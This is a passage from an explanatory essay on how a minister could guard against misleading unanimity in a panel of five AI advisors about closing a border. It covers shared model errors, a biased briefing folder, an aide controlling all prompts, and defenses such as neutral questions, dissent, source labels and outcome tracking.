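A mixed panel prevents one developer from changing every answer, but an aide who writes the instructions for all five models still can. To prevent that, the ministry would have to divide control of the advisors among people who do not report to each other.

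Diversifying the models would not correct a misleading folder, so unanimity could still be weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models share an error and another 5% chance that the folder is misleading. In either case, all five advisors give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. Otherwise, each advisor is independently right 70% of the time. If the minister began at 50-50, a unanimous "close" is 87.3% likely to be right. Removing every error the models share would raise this only to 91.8%. Unanimity would justify 98.6% confidence only if the folder were reliable too.

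Other defenses suit some of these causes better. The table shows which causes each defense could remove or expose on the minister's panel, and how far researchers have tested it.

| Defense | Shared model | Shared folder | Minister's view | One controller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Tests of AI panels |
| Separate answers to a neutral question | No | No | Yes | No | Tests of AI panels and single models |
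| Labels for shared models and sources | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Experiments with human sources |
| Dissent from a separately informed advisor | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Studies of human groups |
| Extra checks after unanimity | Depends on the checks | Depends on the checks | Depends on the checks | Depends on the checks | Theory |
| Outside people and later results | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None on AI panels |

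### Separate answers to a neutral question

If advisors answer before they see each other's work, the leader can at least learn where they first disagreed. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate among copies of a model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as private revision and was no more accurate. In the worst case, the vote chose a wrong answer on 32.3% of problems even though at least one copy had the right one. A leader who saw only the winning recommendation would not have seen those correct answers.

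Some discussion can still help. In ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed round by round, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, but did not improve with further rounds. The minister's staff could therefore save the five separate recommendations, allow one exchange, and show the minister the recommendations from before and after it.

They could also vary how they ask. Yao compared single answers, interviews with follow-up questions, and group discussions. Each format produced many opinions that the others did not, so combining formats produced a wider range of opinions than perfecting one. For example, the trade official persona might mention spoiled medicines when asked follow-up questions, while a discussion with the mayor might bring up commuting nurses. This makes the panel less likely to miss something important, but the additional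 opinions still come from the same models.

It is easier to hide a leader's view from software than from courtiers. An official could ask the models what would happen if the border closed and if it stayed open, without mentioning the minister's plan. Seo and colleagues' experiments on single models suggest this should help, since wrong opinions in a question made every model less accurate. But a model that can search the web may find the minister's speech promising closure, and one that remembers earlier conversations may already know the plan. The folder may also reveal the plan if staff chose documents to support it. Researchers have not tested how well neutral questions work on a whole panel when models can learn the plan in these ways.

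### Showing which answers share a source

A display could tell the minister that one model wrote all five memos, or that all five relied on the border post's report. Experiments with human sources give only moderate hope that this would be enough. Pointing out the overlap helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants, who could calculate how to correct for it, much more than Yousif and colleagues' readers, who could not.

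The display could therefore make this correction for the minister. It could show one recommendation with five roles listed underneath, instead of five recommendations with a small label on each. If two of five models had consulted a hospital and the other three had only read the folder, it could show two sources rather than five votes. This would also counter a danger that Tsuchiya and Baba point out, which is that anyone can create an artificial majority by copying AI advisors in large numbers. This is much harder to do with people. The display would need accurate records of what each model read, and someone other than the aide who controls the panel should keep them.

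Tsuchiya and Baba recommend keeping panels small enough for people to compare the opinions, and highlighting minority views. They also suggest showing conflicting reasons side by side, or having the AIs debate first and summarize the arguments. But they warn that filtering out too much disagreement could make people rely too much on the panel.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, because visible agreement made their participants accept more advice, including wrong advice. The display would also explain how a conflict affects the reliability of the advice and why the assessments differ. But a minister who knows how the display works will take the absence of a warning as a sign of agreement. Mishra and colleagues have not tested this idea, and in their experiment simply showing a conflict did not change decisions.

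Having advisors explain their advice does not solve the problem either. When Mishra and colleagues added written reasons to the advice, participants made the right decision about 3 percentage points more often. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%, but became no better at rejecting wrong advice. A leader who asks five agreeing advisors to explain themselves may become more confident without being more likely to catch a shared mistake.

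### Appointed critics and real dissent

Leaders have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that this method led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation without formal criticism. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which someone proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

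An appointed critic may still be a poor substitute for a sincere one. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who sincerely disagreed with three versions of a devil's advocate. Groups that faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those that faced any of the advocates. In related work published the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, since an appointed critic can be better than none and still less useful than a sincere one.

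It is not obvious what real dissent would be for an AI model, but one practical definition is that a model dissents if it consistently rejects the plan across repeated runs when given a neutral question and no instruction to disagree. If one of the minister's five models does this, its rejection is evidence. If the minister instead tells a model to oppose closure, its opposition is not evidence, but its arguments may be. Suppose one argument is that a third of the nurses at the main hospital live across the border. The minister's staff can check that with the hospital, and it matters whether or not the model would have mentioned it unprompted. They should also tell a model to argue against leaving the border open, then check both sets of objections and compare the ones that turn out to be sound.

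The political scientist Alexander George proposed a more demanding system, called multiple advocacy, in 1972. Advisors with different positions argue before the leader, and an official who favors none of them keeps the debate fair. George thought this would work only if the advisors had roughly equal influence, skill and access to information, and if the leader paid attention and allowed enough time. He based the proposal on studies of American foreign policy rather than experiments.

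AI makes some of these conditions easier to meet. The minister could have one model argue for closing the border and an equally capable one argue for keeping it open, each with its own research team and folder. The separate folders would probably matter more than the models. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier work found debate most useful when the participants had different information. Nobody appears to have tested the full arrangement with AI advisors and a real leader.

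Staged dissent can also make a leader complacent. James Thomson, a former official in the Johnson administration, wrote in 1968 that when George Ball began to question the Vietnam War, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. Ball could feel that he had fought for his view and the others that they had listened, but the policy did not change. An AI critic would make staging dissent easier, because the minister could request an objection in seconds and never have to face the critic again. On Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, a single dissenter often made people less willing to change their answers but no better at telling good advice from bad. A minister who already favors closure might feel more thorough after hearing a critic and still make the same mistake.

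### Unanimity as an alarm

The Sanhedrin's rule of acquitting a defendant whom every judge found guilty suggests another defense, distrusting a panel that agrees completely. A ministry should not copy the rule exactly. A court that fears executing an innocent person can treat acquittal as the safer mistake, but a minister has no similarly safe choice, because leaving the border open may let the disease in. In the earlier examples with five advisors and a small chance of copying or fixing, a unanimous "close" was still at least 80% likely to be right, so doing the opposite would usually have been wrong.

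Using unanimity to trigger extra checks instead would cause many false alarms, because advisors should all agree on easy questions. Suppose 60% of a ministry's questions are so easy that each of five independent advisors is right 98% of the time, and on the rest each is right 70% of the time. The panel would be unanimous on about 61% of all questions, and about 89% of those would be easy. Officials who had to investigate every unanimous answer would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

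The staff could reduce false alarms by writing down, before they consult the panel, whether they expect competent advisors to disagree. If they expected disagreement about closing the border and all five models recommended closing it, they would investigate. The dissent deficit of Sasahara and colleagues can make a similar comparison statistically, but only over a long series of questions.

An investigation of the border decision could begin with the easiest checks. The staff could ask again with the opposite view in the question, remove the border post's report from the folder, and have someone outside the aide's office read the hidden instructions. If the panel still recommends closure without the report, the bad case count alone did not produce the agreement. If the recommendation changes, the report is the first document for the minister to verify.

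The minister should not assume that a divided panel is reliable because it didn't set off an alarm for unanimity. When fourteen independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. A close vote is some evidence that nobody fixed all the answers, but it should still lower the minister's confidence in the majority's answer.

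### Asking people and checking results

A call to the border post could help the minister more than fifteen more models would. If an official there says the count includes everyone with a cough, the minister has found the error in the folder. A doctor at a clinic in the town could provide a separate count. These sources would not share the models' training or the aide's instructions, although they might still repeat the same rumor or say what they think the minister wants to hear.

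The minister should also hear from people whom the decision would hurt, such as families with relatives on the other side, shopkeepers and hospital patients. They may mention things that no one thought to put in a prompt, and they can say whether they would accept a weekly crossing point. The staff should collect their views before anyone shows them the panel's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence their answers. Someone independent of the minister could run the meetings, so that people with permits or jobs at stake can speak more freely.

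The ministry should also record the panel's forecasts and compare them with what happens. Over twenty unanimous forecasts, the chance of two or more mistakes would be about 3% if each forecast had a 98.6% chance of being right, as for five independent advisors, but about 74% if each had an 87.3% chance, as when copying is possible. The ministry could therefore learn from even a fairly short record that it has been overestimating the panel.

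Forecasts have to be specific for this to work. If the minister closes the border and no outbreak follows, nobody can be sure there would have been one had it stayed open. The ministry should ask for predictions it can check whatever the minister decides, such as the number of cases in the neighboring town next month. A good record is also weak evidence against deliberate deception, because an aide could leave nineteen forecasts alone and change the twentieth.
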